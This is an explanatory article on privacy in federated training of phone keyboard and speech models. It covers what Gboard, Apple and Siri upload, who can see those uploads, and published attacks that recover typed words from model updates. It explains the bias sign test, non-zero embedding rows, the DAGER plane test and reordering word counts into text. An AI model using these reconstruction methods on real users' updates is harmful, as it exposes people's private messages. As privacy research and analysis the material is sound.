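# Privacy in federated training of language models: what leaves the device and what it reveals about a user's words

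## How a language model is trained on users' devices

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model on data held by many separate devices or organisations. A central server sends out the current model, each participant trains a copy on its own data, and the server combines the results into a better model. The server is not meant to see the data itself. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, and phone keyboards were among the first products to use the method. According to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, it is now the default way to train the on-device language models of Gboard, Google's keyboard, on users' text. Apple has built its own system for the QuickType keyboard and Siri.

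Federated training suits keyboards because people write differently in chat than in Wikipedia articles, which makes public text a poor substitute, and because what they type includes passwords and personal messages. In the original design, the text stays on the phone and the server receives only numbers that the phone computes from it. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's newest system, in which phones instead upload the text itself, encrypted so that only approved programs on protected server hardware can read it.

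### One message, one round

*Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (Hard et al., 2018) uses the phrase "I love you too" as an example. After someone types "I love you" into a messaging app, Gboard suggests "and", "too" and "so much".

A phone keyboard suggests words using a language model, which assigns a probability to every word on its list, given the words so far. The keyboard shows the most likely ones. A token is the unit that such a model reads and predicts, and it can be a word or a piece of a word. The Gboard model of 2018 used whole words from a list of 10,000, with special tokens for the start and end of a sentence and one token that replaced any word not on the list. An unusual surname would have reached the model only as that replacement token. The model's behaviour depended on its weights, which were 1.4 million adjustable numbers.

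Training changes the weights so that the model predicts real text better. Typed text needs no human labelling because the next word the person typed is the right answer. Suppose someone types "too" after "I love you". If the model gave "too" a probability of 20%, its error, measured as the negative natural logarithm of that probability, is about 1.6. At 50%, it would be about 0.7. For each of the 1.4 million weights, the software calculates how the error would change if that weight moved slightly. The resulting list of numbers is the gradient. Moving every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error makes the model slightly more likely to suggest "too" next time.

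The keyboard saves recent text on the phone, and training runs later, when the phone is idle, usually at night. *Applied Federated Learning* (Yang, Andrew and colleagues, 2018) describes the routine for another Gboard model, which decides when to show a search suggestion. A small database on the phone keeps entries for a limited time. When it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network, the phone contacts the server and gives the name of the population it belongs to, but nothing that identifies the device or its owner. Once enough phones have checked in, the server sends each of them the current model, instructions for training it, and criteria for picking examples from the database, such as a range of dates.

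The phone makes one or more passes over its examples, adjusting the weights as it goes. It then subtracts the weights it received from its final weights and uploads the difference, called the update, along with a few operational figures such as the error during training. The server sets a minimum delay before the phone may check in again, so that no device takes part too often.

In the 2018 next-word model, the typist contributed 1.4 million small positive and negative numbers. The word "too" was not among them as text, and the message was one of about 400 sentences that an average phone processed in a round.

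### Averaging the updates

The server's part is simple arithmetic. If K phones send updates Δ₁ to Δ_K, and phone k trained on n_k examples out of N in all, then

new weights = old weights + (n₁Δ₁ + n₂Δ₂ + … + n_KΔ_K) / N

Federated averaging adds the mean of the phones' updates to the old model weights. The mean counts each phone in proportion to how much text it holds, so people who type more have more influence on the shared model. Suppose one model weight is 0.50. A phone with 400 sentences computes an update of +0.04, a second with 100 sentences computes −0.01, and a third, also with 100, computes +0.03. The weighted mean is 0.03, so the new weight is 0.53. A plain mean, which counts every phone equally, would give 0.52.

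A round's cohort is the set of phones whose updates are averaged together. Hard and colleagues needed between 100 and 500 updates to close a round, and their model converged after 3,000 rounds. Training took four to five days and used 600 million sentences from 1.5 million phones. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) reports cohorts of hundreds to thousands of devices.

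In federated averaging, each phone takes many training steps between uploads instead of sending a single gradient and waiting for the next model. McMahan and colleagues chose this method because connections, not processors, were the bottleneck. They tested both approaches on next-word prediction with 10 million public social-network posts, grouped by author to imitate phones. With 200 authors sampled per round, sending single gradients took 820 rounds to reach 10.5% accuracy, and federated averaging took 35. An observer who sees an update after one step has the gradient multiplied by a constant, whereas an update after many steps is a sum of gradients, each computed from a different batch of text and at slightly different weights.

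Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) stress in their survey, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, that the partly trained models sent to devices during training never make live suggestions. Engineers check the final model and try it on some users before releasing it in stages to make suggestions on users' phones.

The federated model was also more accurate. Hard and colleagues trained the same model on a server with about 7.5 billion sentences from users who had agreed to share snippets. On text held on phones, the server-trained model's first suggestion was right 15.0% of the time, and the federated model's was right 15.8% of the time. Much of the difference is probably because the snippets were short and came only from Google's own apps, while the phones held whole messages from any app.

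### Sending counts instead

Phones can contribute n-gram counts, which are much simpler than a model update. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and an n-gram model predicts the next word from how often sequences occur. If "I love you" appears 5,000 times in a body of text and "I love you too" appears 1,000 times, the model gives "too" a probability of roughly 20% after "I love you". When it has no match for a long sequence, it uses a shorter one. Before Gboard switched to a neural model, its main English model was an n-gram model with sequences of up to five words and 1.25 million entries.

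A server can build such a table without collecting messages. Each phone counts the sequences in its own text and sends the counts, which the server adds up. The phone sends no weights or gradients, and one upload can be enough. Google calls this federated analytics and uses it to find new words, because a neural model with a fixed word list cannot suggest a word that is missing from the list. Google Research's *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* covers several ways of finding these words. Google has since moved some of this counting onto protected server hardware, as Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes.

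The form of the finished model does not show what the phones sent. In *Federated Learning of N-gram Language Models* (2019), the phones trained a neural network and uploaded ordinary updates. The server then converted the network into an n-gram model, because n-gram models run faster on phones.

### Millions of phones or a few organisations

Organisations also use federated learning to train models together. Daly and colleagues cite hospitals that trained a model on their medical records and banks that trained fraud detection on their financial data. Researchers call this setting cross-silo and training on phones cross-device. The steps are the same in both, but almost every number that matters for privacy is different.

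Avent and colleagues give typical sizes for federated training. Training across organisations involves 2 to 100 participants, which the server can identify individually and which may take part in every round. Training across devices draws on a population of a million to ten billion devices, of which 50 to 5,000 take part in each round. A given phone will probably take part only once, and 5% or more of the phones in a round drop out when somebody unplugs them or the network fails.

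One phone's update is a small part of an average over many phones, but when only a few hospitals train a model together, one hospital's update may be a third of the average. A phone usually holds one person's words, while a hospital holds the records of thousands of patients, so hiding which hospital a pattern came from is not the same as hiding which patient it came from. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Cross-Silo Federated Learning with Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) proposes an encryption scheme for organisations, assuming that some of them will try to infer what data their competitors hold.

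### Who can look, and at what

McMahan and colleagues presented federated learning at a conference in 2017. They argued that it sends less information, in keeping with data minimisation, the principle that a service should collect only what a task needs. An update, they argued, can never contain more information than the text behind it, because no computation on data adds information about that data. This limits what an update can leak but does not show how much an actual update leaks. They also wrote that some trust in the server is still needed, and a footnote describes a simple kind of model whose gradient shows exactly which words a user has entered.

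Later writers have been blunter. Avent and colleagues state that basic federated learning carries no formal guarantee of privacy, and the European Union's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025) warns organisations not to assume that the uploads or the resulting model are anonymous. How exposed the typist is depends on who is looking. With plain federated averaging and no further protection, the possible observers are these:

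| Observer | What it sees | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Honest-but-curious server: follows the procedure but tries to learn what it can | Every participant's update in every round, and every version of the model | Nothing |
| Malicious server | The same | The model and the instructions that each participant receives |
| Another participant | The current model, in each round it joins | Its own update |
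| Anyone who holds the finished model | The model's suggestions, or its weights as well | Nothing |

The first row covers a company whose engineers run the system as designed, and also an intruder who can read the server's memory without altering anything. Hard and colleagues acknowledged that users had to trust the server not to scrutinise single uploads. Zhang and colleagues report that Google's service for receiving updates neither logs them individually nor gives anyone access to them, and that access controls, sign-off by several people and code review enforce this. The company applies these rules to itself, and phone owners had no means of checking what ran on the server. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the total, is meant to replace some of that trust. It is needed because attacks on Gboard's next-word model have recovered typed words with high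 accuracy, as Suliman and Leith (2022) showed in *Two Models are Better than One*.

A malicious server can learn more than one that follows the protocol because it can change what the phones compute. It might send one phone a model altered so that the phone's update reveals more than it otherwise would. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) considers a server that sends participants different weights and learns about their data from how their updates differ. A phone has no obvious way to notice, since it sees only its own copy of the model.

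Participants never receive each other's updates directly. Someone with full control of their own phone can read the model it receives, but this may happen only once during training, and they learn little about any one of hundreds of strangers. An organisation that takes part in every round can compare each model with the previous one, and under plain averaging the difference is the mean update. If only two organisations take part, with equal weight, either can recover the other's update by doubling the mean and subtracting its own.

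The last group is by far the largest, since a finished keyboard model may go to hundreds of millions of devices. Most people can only type and watch the suggestions, but someone who breaks into the app's files can read the weights. Neither sees any update, but both can look for text that the model has memorised, such as a phrase that only one user ever typed. Google's own engineers are better placed than the public to do this, because those with permission can examine the model after every round, not just at the end. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what is released, addresses the risk from this group in particular. Zhang and colleagues put it first for Gboard's language models because far more people can attack a published model than a guarded server.

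## What deployed systems send from the phone

What a server can learn depends first on what the phone uploads. Most of the public evidence comes from the companies' own engineering papers, help pages and privacy notices, and the rest comes from researchers who have reverse-engineered the apps. Companies revise their help pages without notice, and Google's older wording no longer describes everything Gboard does, so the dates below matter.

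### Typed text

Gboard's next-word models were long trained only on model updates sent from phones. The June 2026 version of Google's help page *Learn how Gboard gets better* says that federated learning "doesn't send the text you speak or type to Google". But in March 2025 Google Research had already described phones that save typed words missing from the dictionary, encrypt them and upload them to protected server hardware. By September 2026 Daly and colleagues were reporting language models trained on uploaded, encrypted text. In these newer systems text does leave the phone, and the promise to users is that only approved programs can read it.

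The earlier method of finding new words sent less. *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes how phones vote on the beginnings of words. If the server had already learned that "COV" was a common beginning, a phone whose owner had typed "COVID-19" would vote for "COVI", adding random noise to the vote before sending it.

Google's protection of Gboard updates varied by model and year. In 2022 Suliman and Leith noted that the app did not use secure aggregation, although Google's researchers had proposed it six years earlier. Gascón and Raykova (2026) write in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that the protocol's use was limited because phones had to stay online through several exchanges with the server. Zhang and colleagues report that in June 2023 Google launched its first language model trained with both secure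 aggregation and differential privacy, for next-word prediction in US English. Google tells users that its texting app also uses secure aggregation for the summaries of model changes it sends.

Apple's keyboard sends two kinds of material, one of which is model updates. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Apple, describes how these are handled. The phone adds random noise to its update and encrypts the result with a public key made for that training round. Apple's server stores the encrypted updates in a database until enough have arrived. A program that holds the private key only briefly then decrypts them in random order and averages them in memory. This design did not include secure aggregation, so Apple's software handled individual updates, though with noise added.

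The other kind is closer to a count. Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* describes how, when someone uses a word or an emoji that Apple wants to learn about, the phone immediately randomises the record and stores it, then later sends a random sample of such records. An archived 2022 copy of Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* lists keyboard and emoji suggestions among the uses and gives 18 months as the maximum retention period. Apple has since used similar noised signals to build artificial emails that resemble real ones in aggregate, so it can test features such as summaries without collecting anyone's emails.

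### Spoken words

Apple began by using phones to tune settings for Siri, a smaller task than federated learning. The speech recogniser on the phone builds a personal vocabulary from sources such as the owner's contacts, search history and frequently visited places, and about 30 settings control how it does so. Phones try different settings on stored recordings, estimate the error rate of each and upload the scores. Paulik and colleagues point out that a handful of scores reveals much less than a model update containing very many numbers.

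Apple also collects Siri requests directly. According to its *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated February 2026, Apple stores transcripts of the requests by default for up to two years and may use them to fine-tune Siri and its speech recognition. Staff may review some transcripts, and Apple may keep those longer. The phone may also send the names of contacts, the labels given to people in photos and the names of installed apps. Apple does not store the audio, or the text of dictated messages, unless the user opts in. Under *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, dated October 2026, Apple may then store the recordings too, and its employees may listen to a sample. Apple also promises never to train its foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind its newer AI features, on personal data unless the user chooses to allow it, but this promise does not stop it from tuning Siri on transcripts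 by default.

Google says federated learning plays a minor part in its speech recognition. In May 2026 it explained that it trains most of its speech models on audio that users have agreed to let it store. It also uses a method it calls ephemeral learning, in which a model learns from audio held in a server's short-term memory for a few minutes at most. In 2024 Google warned Gboard users on a help page that it might learn from their dictation this way even if they donated no recordings. The same passage in the June 2026 version of the page mentions only federated learning, although Google still listed ephemeral learning among its methods a month earlier.

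Federated learning improves detection of the phrase "Hey Google". According to Google's *Your data stays private while Assistant's activation technologies improve*, the phone saves short recordings of times when the assistant activated or nearly did, trains on them and uploads a summary of the model changes. Ordinary requests still go to Google's servers to be answered, even when the phone keeps a copy.

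When users of the Recorder app on Google's Pixel phones switch on "Improve for everyone", their phones encrypt and upload some of their transcripts. A language model on protected hardware sorts these into topics such as business meetings or reminders, and only noised counts of the topics leave that hardware, according to Lagzdin and Ramage's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (2025). Google's Recorder help page, *Save & share recordings & transcripts*, says the app learns from aggregate trends without users' data being accessible to anyone, including Google, but does not mention that encrypted transcripts leave the phone.

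Less is public about systems outside Google and Apple. Daly and colleagues briefly describe Papaya, a Meta system in which phones compute updates and protected server hardware combines them. They do not describe its settings or say what text, if any, it uses. The table compares the systems, with separate rows where a company has changed its design or uses more than one route.

| System | What stays on the phone | What the phone uploads | Protection | What the user can switch off |
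|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard next-word models, original design | Typed text | Model update | Access controls; differential privacy from 2022; secure aggregation for some models from 2023 | Federated learning, on by default |
| Gboard language models, 2026 design | Text not chosen for training | Encrypted text | Protected hardware; differential privacy | Federated learning, on by default |
| Gboard new words, 2024 | Whole words | Votes on word beginnings | Noise added on the phone; server keeps only totals | Gboard's learning settings |
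| Gboard new words, from 2025 | Other typed text | Encrypted words missing from the dictionary | Protected hardware; noised counts | Gboard's learning settings |
| Apple keyboard | Typed text | Noised updates; noised usage records | Noise added on the phone; encryption | Sharing with Apple, off until the user opts in |
| Siri, federated tuning | Test recordings and personal vocabulary | Error scores | Apple removes identifiers when logging | Sharing with Apple, off until the user opts in |
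| Siri, ordinary requests | Audio, if the phone can process it | Audio, if the phone cannot; transcripts and related data | Random identifier that changes several times an hour | Siri itself; storage of audio is opt-in |
| "Hey Google" detection | Recordings, transcripts and images saved for training | Summary of model changes | None stated for the summary beyond combining it with others | Federated learning, off by default |
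| Gboard voice donation | Nothing that the user donates | Audio snippets, usually up to 15 seconds | No link to the account; deletion within 18 months | Donation, off until the user agrees |
| Recorder topic counts | Transcripts not chosen for upload | Encrypted transcripts | Protected hardware; noised counts | "Improve for everyone" |
| Google Messages | Message text | Summary of model changes | Secure aggregation | "Improve Messages", on by default |
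| Meta's Papaya | Training data | Model update | Protected hardware combines updates | Not documented |

### When a phone takes part

According to Daly and colleagues, a phone trains for Gboard only when it is idle, charging and on Wi-Fi, with enough charge in its battery. Apple's 2021 system had nearly the same conditions and also required the phone to prove that it was a genuine device whose owner had opted in.

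The conditions spare the owner's battery and data allowance, but they also affect whose words reach the model. Daly and colleagues report that about 35.5 million phones met the conditions at some point while Google trained a Japanese model for 38 days on its older system. Of these, 8.5 million, or about one in four, contributed to the model. Another 20.5 million never received any work from the server, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it, for instance because conditions changed partway through. The server was more likely to pick phones that were often available, or available at unpopular hours, so someone who charges a phone at an odd time of day would have been more likely to contribute.

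The phone keeps its copy of the text or audio for different lengths of time in different systems. In the 2024 search for new words, Gboard phones drew on words collected over 60 days. "Hey Google" recordings and transcripts may stay on the phone for up to 63 days. The phone may save up to 20 recordings a day of near activations, when the assistant almost woke up. Each transcript covers at most the first 20 words heard.

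Apple's system lets each app limit what the phone stores by keeping only a random sample of interactions, deleting records after a set number of days, or overwriting the oldest records once it holds a certain number. Paulik and colleagues do not say how long Apple's own apps keep records. The stored data stays encrypted after a restart until the owner first unlocks the phone, so the encryption protects a phone stolen while switched off better than one stolen during daily use.

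### What travels with the upload

An upload comes with information of its own, which can identify someone even if the update or count gives nothing away.

Taking part in training can reveal which group a phone belongs to. Google trains separate Gboard models for British English, Indian English, Norwegian and other languages and regions, so a phone that contributes to the Norwegian model reveals that its owner probably types in Norwegian. Apple's phones download a list of available tasks and check locally whether they qualify, based on phone model, operating system version or the kind of data they hold, such as dictation. Apple's server therefore does not need those details in advance, but a phone that returns a result reveals that it met the conditions. The phone also reports how many records each app has stored, which is a rough measure of how much the owner uses a feature.

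The server can also record when an upload arrives, but this reveals little about when the owner typed the text, since training usually happens hours later. Apple's usage records omit the time of the original event, and the phone delays sending them.

Every upload also comes from a network address. A Gboard request carries this address, a key shared by many phones, and a token that helps Google confirm that the request comes from a real phone rather than a network of automated ones. Zhang and colleagues state that the token contains no device identifier and that Google's service discards all three before it combines the updates. Apple's server likewise removes addresses and identifiers when it logs results. Both companies still receive the address first, and for Siri, Apple may use it to estimate the phone's location.

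Siri transcripts carry a random identifier that the phone generates and replaces several times an hour. Apple says it is not tied to the user's account. Requests made within a few minutes of each other may still have the same identifier, so a name in one request could reveal who made the next.

Google's wider telemetry, the technical data that Android phones send, is much easier to trace to a person. In earlier work that Suliman and Leith cite, Douglas Leith of Trinity College Dublin found that most of this traffic carries an Android ID, a number assigned to the phone. Other data that Google Play Services collects links the Android ID to the phone's serial number, its IMEI (which identifies the handset to mobile networks) and the owner's Google account. Many people give Google their phone number when they create that account, and their bank card details when they pay for an app.

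These measurements do not cover training uploads. Suliman and Leith extracted the model from the app and computed updates themselves to see what words could be recovered; they did not intercept the updates Gboard sends. Leith's findings are therefore compatible with Zhang and colleagues' later statement that Gboard's training requests contain no device identifiers. But Google receives both the training uploads and the data Leith measured from the same phone, and it could try to match them if it kept network addresses and arrival times for both. The only assurance that it does not is Google's own account of what it deletes.

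### What users can control

Google enables federated learning by default in Gboard and Google Messages, but not for "Hey Google". In Gboard, the "Personalize for you" setting controls learning for the owner's use, and "Improve for everyone" controls learning for the shared models. A separate command deletes everything Gboard has saved on the phone.

Apple asks for consent before federated training, and when a user withdraws it, the phone clears the data it had stored for that training. According to Apple's *Device Analytics & Privacy* (2025), iPhone owners can see the reports they have sent under Analytics Data in the phone's privacy settings. Google's Gboard help page describes no equivalent. Apple's *Translation & Privacy* (2026) calls the Siri opt-in both "Improve Siri & Dictation" and "Improve Siri & Apple Intelligence". If a user declines it, Apple does not store the recordings but still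 stores transcripts of Siri requests. Apple's notice gives no way to use Siri without this storage.

None of these settings undoes past training. Clearing the phone removes text that future training rounds might have used, but the server has already averaged the phone's earlier updates into a model that other phones may be running.

### What outsiders could check

In the older systems, an expert could check the phone's half of the process. Daly and colleagues say this took "substantial effort", since it meant inspecting the compiled app for protections such as secure aggregation. Suliman and Leith recovered the next-word model from the Gboard app, including its dictionary of 9,502 words, and found that secure aggregation was missing. Google also publishes the code that Gboard uses to contact its training service.

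In 2025 Google Research acknowledged that users had no way to inspect how it aggregated their data. Outsiders could not verify the claims that Google discards network addresses, keeps no log of individual updates and combines them immediately, because all of these concern what happens after an upload arrives. They also could not verify Apple's statement that its server holds the decryption key only briefly. Apple's settings page shows the phone's owner what it sent, but not what the company did with the data.

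Where a protection is applied affects whether outsiders can verify it. Apple's noise and Gboard's noised votes came from code on the phone, which a determined expert could examine. The noise behind Gboard's published differential privacy guarantees was mostly added on Google's server, so an outsider could check the mathematics but could not confirm that the server had run the calculation. Google's 2026 redesign is meant to close this gap by publishing the server programs that are allowed to read the uploads.

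## Why updates and word counts contain the words themselves

Every change that training makes to a next-word model's weights depends on the words the person typed. For some weights, anyone with the update can work out by hand how the change depends on those words. The simplest of these are the output biases. Each word in the vocabulary has one bias, a number that the model adds to that word's score in every context.

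### The output bias is close to a word count

At each point in a text, the model condenses the words so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, h. It then gives every word k in the vocabulary a score, z_k = w_k · h + b_k, where w_k is a row of weights belonging to word k and b_k is its bias. The model turns the scores into probabilities:

p(k) = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_V))

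V is the number of words in the vocabulary. If the person then types word a, the error is −ln p(a), which is the same as

−z_a + ln(e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_V))

If b_k rises slightly, the second part of the error grows at a rate of p(k), whichever word k is. The first part shrinks at a rate of 1, but only if k is the word the person typed. The gradient for b_k is therefore p(k) − 1 for the typed word and p(k) for every other word.

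Training adds these values up over all the predictions in a text. The sum of the p(k) terms is the number of times the model expected word k, and the sum of the 1s is the number of times the person typed it. So, over a whole text,

gradient for b_k = expected count of k − actual count of k

An untrained model with a vocabulary of six words ("I", "love", "you", "too", "so" and "much") gives each word a probability of 1/6 at every prediction. If someone types "I love you", the model makes three predictions, so the expected count of each word is 3 × 1/6 = 0.5. The gradient for each word is its expected count minus its actual count, which is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 for "I", "love" and "you", and 0.5 − 0 = +0.5 for "too", "so" and "much". Anyone who sees these six numbers can tell which three words were typed.

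The model never gives any word a probability of exactly zero, so a word the person did not type has an expected count above zero and an actual count of zero. Its gradient is therefore always positive, and a negative gradient proves that the word was in the text. Suliman and Leith built their attack on this sign test, which they trace to earlier work on image classifiers. There the test exposes only the image's label, such as "cat", but in next-word prediction the labels are the words the person typed.

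A positive value doesn't show that the person never typed the word, because the model may have overestimated the probability of a word they did type. The invented figures below are for one longer text. The last column shows how far each bias moves in one training step with a learning rate of 0.001, which sets the size of the step.

| Word | Expected count | Times typed | Gradient for its bias | Change in its bias |
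|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 5 | 3 | +2 | −0.002 |
| dinner | 0.4 | 1 | −0.6 | +0.0006 |
| biopsy | 0.01 | 2 | −1.99 | +0.00199 |
| giraffe | 0.01 | 0 | +0.01 | −0.00001 |

The sign test misses "the", although the person typed it three times. But the size of its gradient still distinguishes it from "giraffe", and an attacker who can estimate how often the model would expect "the" in a text of that length can subtract the gradient from that estimate to get roughly three. The leak is most precise for unusual words. The model hardly expected "biopsy", so its gradient is almost exactly minus the number of times the person typed it. Unusual words also tend to reveal the most about a person. Suliman and Leith point out that even an unordered list of words would be enough for keyword surveillance.

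### Which way the weights move

Phones send the change in the weights, whose sign is the opposite of the gradient's. Training moves each weight against its gradient:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The change is therefore −(learning rate × gradient), and the bias of an underestimated word goes up.

The published Gboard example appears to have the sign reversed. Suliman and Leith trained the model for one step on the sentence "learning online is not so private", with a learning rate of 0.001. They list the new weights minus the old ones for the six typed words, and all six differences are negative, at about −0.001. The paper's procedure picks out the negative entries, but under its own update rule the entries for typed words should be positive. The sizes are right, since dividing them by the learning rate gives between 0.994 and 0.998, as the identity predicts for words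 typed once that the model expected between 0.002 and 0.006 times. The most likely explanation is that the table shows old minus new. The attack works with either sign convention, but someone who followed the printed procedure literally would get nearly the whole dictionary except the typed words.

In federated averaging, a phone takes many training steps before it uploads, which complicates the arithmetic. With plain gradient steps of a fixed size, each step still adds a word's actual count minus its expected count, multiplied by the learning rate, to that word's bias. The expected counts change between steps as the model gets better at predicting the text it is training on. But every step lowers the bias of a word the person didn't type, so an increase still proves that they typed it. If the software averages the errors in a batch instead of adding them, the changes are smaller but have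 the same signs.

The server has the old weights and the learning rate because it sent them, and it needs nothing else for this calculation. Since the identity is a sum, it also holds for a total over many phones. That total reveals the words the whole cohort typed, but not who typed which.

### What the output weights record about order

The biases carry no information about word order, but the rows of weights w_k do. Their gradient has the same form as the bias gradient, except that the model multiplies each term by the hidden state at that point:

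gradient for w_k = sum over predictions of (p(k) − 1 if the person typed k, otherwise p(k)) × h

If the person typed a word once and the model did not expect it, that word's row in the gradient is very nearly −h, where h is the hidden state, the model's condensed version of everything before the word. In "I love you too", the row for "too" would be close to the negative of the hidden state after "I love you". An attacker cannot simply decode a hidden state back into words, but can guess "I love you", run the model on the guess and compare. Every participant has the model, and its hidden state depends only on the preceding words, so a correct guess reproduces the phone's hidden state exactly.

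Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, use this comparison to choose the next word when they rebuild sentences. The comparison is noisier than the example suggests because every row also contains a background term made up of the p(k) parts from all the other positions in the text. When several people typed the same word, its row also mixes the hidden states of all their sentences. To correct for this, they subtract what the rows have in common before comparing them, and they also factor in how fluent each continuation is according to the model.

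### Input rows: zero for every absent word

Models also keep a row of numbers, called an embedding, for each word on the input side. When the input contains "love", the model looks up that word's row and computes with those numbers. In Gboard's model, each row has 96 numbers.

A word's input row affects the error only if the word occurs in the text. Changing the row for "giraffe" cannot alter the error on "I love you", so its gradient is exactly zero in all 96 places. The rows for words that do occur almost never have a zero gradient. The attacker can therefore find the message's vocabulary by listing the rows with non-zero gradients, without estimating expected counts. This list includes common words such as "the" that the sign test can miss.

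If the message is just "I love you", the model reads "I" and "love" to predict "love" and "you". It never reads "you" as an input, so that word shows up only on the output side.

In *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models*, Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2022) start their attack from the non-zero rows of the word-embedding gradient, which reveal the set of words in the text. They credit this observation to a 2019 paper by Melis and colleagues. The size of each row's gradient also gives a rough idea of how often the word occurs. In models that have an embedding for each position in a sentence, the last non-zero position shows the length of the longest sentence. As a defence, Gupta and colleagues propose freezing the word embeddings, so that the phone never computes a change to them. This reduced accuracy only slightly when training began from a model already trained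 on public text, and more when it began from scratch.

Many models tie their embeddings, meaning they use one table for both input and output, so the row that represents "love" as an input also scores "love" as a prediction. This saves a lot of memory, but it also makes the gradient less revealing. The gradient of a shared row is the sum of an input part, which is zero for absent words, and an output part, which is non-zero for nearly every word because the model gave every word some probability. A non-zero row by itself therefore no longer shows that the user typed the word.

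Shrikanth and colleagues recovered 866 of a text's 921 distinct tokens, with no false entries, from the non-zero gradient rows of a model with separate input and output tables. On GPT-2, an older OpenAI model with one shared table, they had to keep the 4,096 rows with the largest gradients. These included 875 of the 906 distinct tokens in the text, but only about one row in five was correct. The researchers add that shared tables are standard in small models meant for phones, which are the models most likely to be trained there.

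Gboard's model also used one table for its input and output embeddings. This did little to hide users' words, because the output biases are not in that table and their gradient is the same whether or not the embeddings are tied.

### Testing each word against the gradient

Freezing or tying the embeddings does not stop text from leaking through the layers above them. *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) shows how to test any candidate token against the gradient of the first attention layer, which relates the words of a text to each other. The test does not need the gradient of the embeddings.

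Each token enters that layer as a vector, a list of d numbers, where d is the model's hidden dimension. The layer multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights. Training computes a gradient for this matrix, and every column of the gradient is a weighted sum of the vectors of the tokens in the batch. The coefficients in the sum depend on the errors, and the attacker does not know them but does not need them.

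Suppose d is 3 and the batch has two tokens, with vectors (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). Every column of the gradient is then x times the first vector plus y times the second, or (x, y, 2x + y), for some x and y. The third number is always twice the first plus the second, so all the columns lie on one plane. The attacker can work out this plane from the gradient and check each word in the vocabulary against it. The two real tokens pass. A word with the vector (2, 1, 4) fails, since 2 × 2 + 1 is 5, so it was not in the batch. A wrong word could pass by accident, but the probability that a vector picked at random lies exactly on the plane is zero.

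If the batch also contains a third token, (0, 0, 1), weighted sums of the three vectors can reach any point in the space, so every word in the vocabulary passes and the test is useless. In general, the test works only if the batch contains fewer tokens than the hidden dimension. Petrov and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the vocabulary, which a server always does, and that no token's error is a weighted sum of the other tokens' errors. Because computers round numbers, in practice the test accepts any word whose vector is close enough to a weighted sum of the gradient's columns.

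This lets the attacker test GPT-2's 50,257 tokens one at a time instead of searching an astronomical number of possible batches of text. Petrov and colleagues then repeat the test on the second attention layer, where the vector for a token depends on the words before it. A candidate passes there only if the whole beginning of the sentence is right, so the attacker can extend a sentence one word at a time and discard wrong candidates. For a batch of 32 sentences and 391 tokens, the first test cut the possible opening words from about 50,000 to fewer than 300, and the second left only the correct 32.

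The hidden dimension limits how much text can be recovered from a batch, and larger models have larger hidden dimensions. GPT-2's is 768, while that of Meta's LLaMA-2 with 7 billion weights is 4,096, so LLaMA-2 leaks more text per batch. Petrov and colleagues confirmed this with a batch of 128 short sentences, which they rebuilt almost completely on LLaMA-2 but mostly failed to rebuild on GPT-2. Extra passes over the same text do not count toward the limit, because the same tokens contribute nearly the same vectors each time, as long as the weights change little between passes.

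Old phone keyboards far exceeded this limit. Gboard's model was a recurrent network, not a transformer, but the argument about weighted sums applies to any layer that multiplies its inputs by a matrix. Each word entered the model as 96 numbers, so text with more than about 96 different words would fill the whole space. An average phone contributed 400 sentences of around four words, or some 1,600 words in all. The biases have no such limit, which is one reason the sign test suits keyboards, while the plane test suits hospitals or banks that fine-tune large models on small batches.

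The hidden dimension also limits one method of recovering text, not what a gradient contains. Shrikanth and colleagues instead use the first feed-forward layer, which expands each token into a longer list of numbers. In GPT-2 that list has 3,072 entries, while the hidden dimension is 768. The limit there depends on the number of different tokens, so repeated words do not count against it. When they find a sentence, they subtract its share from the gradient and search what is left. They recovered exact sentences from summed gradients covering up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension. Repeated words still make recovery harder, because the gradient merges all the places where a word occurs, and the method failed on very large sums.

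### Putting counted words back in order

Even counts of single words, which look safer than gradients, can reveal a lot about a text. Fillmore, Goldberg and Zhu (2008), in *Document Recovery from Bag-of-Word Indices*, took the word counts of emails, medical case notes and other documents and searched for the most natural order, judged by how often short word sequences appeared on the web in Google's data. This was accurate for short texts. One case note read "He was not wearing a helmet and was seen unconscious when paramedics arrived". The reconstruction changed the word order but kept every fact, describing a man who was unconscious when paramedics arrived and "was seen not wearing a helmet". When the researchers first removed common words such as "not" and "and" from the counts, the search had to guess them, and the reconstruction described him as conscious and wearing a helmet.

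Du, Ackerschewski and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstructing Shuffled Text*, had less success with a newer tool. They fine-tuned a large language model to rebuild texts that scholars had scrambled so they could share copyrighted works. The reported results were mixed and mostly poor, since word order is hard to guess when the only evidence is what sounds natural.

Counts of word pairs, or bigrams, are much better evidence of the original text because the pairs overlap. Suppose a phone sends a count of one for each of "the station", "meet me", "outside the", "station tonight" and "me outside". "Meet" is the only word that never comes second in a pair, so the text starts there. Matching each pair's second word to the first word of the next gives "meet me outside the station tonight", the only order that uses all five pairs. The counts also give the text's length, which is always one word more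 than the number of pairs.

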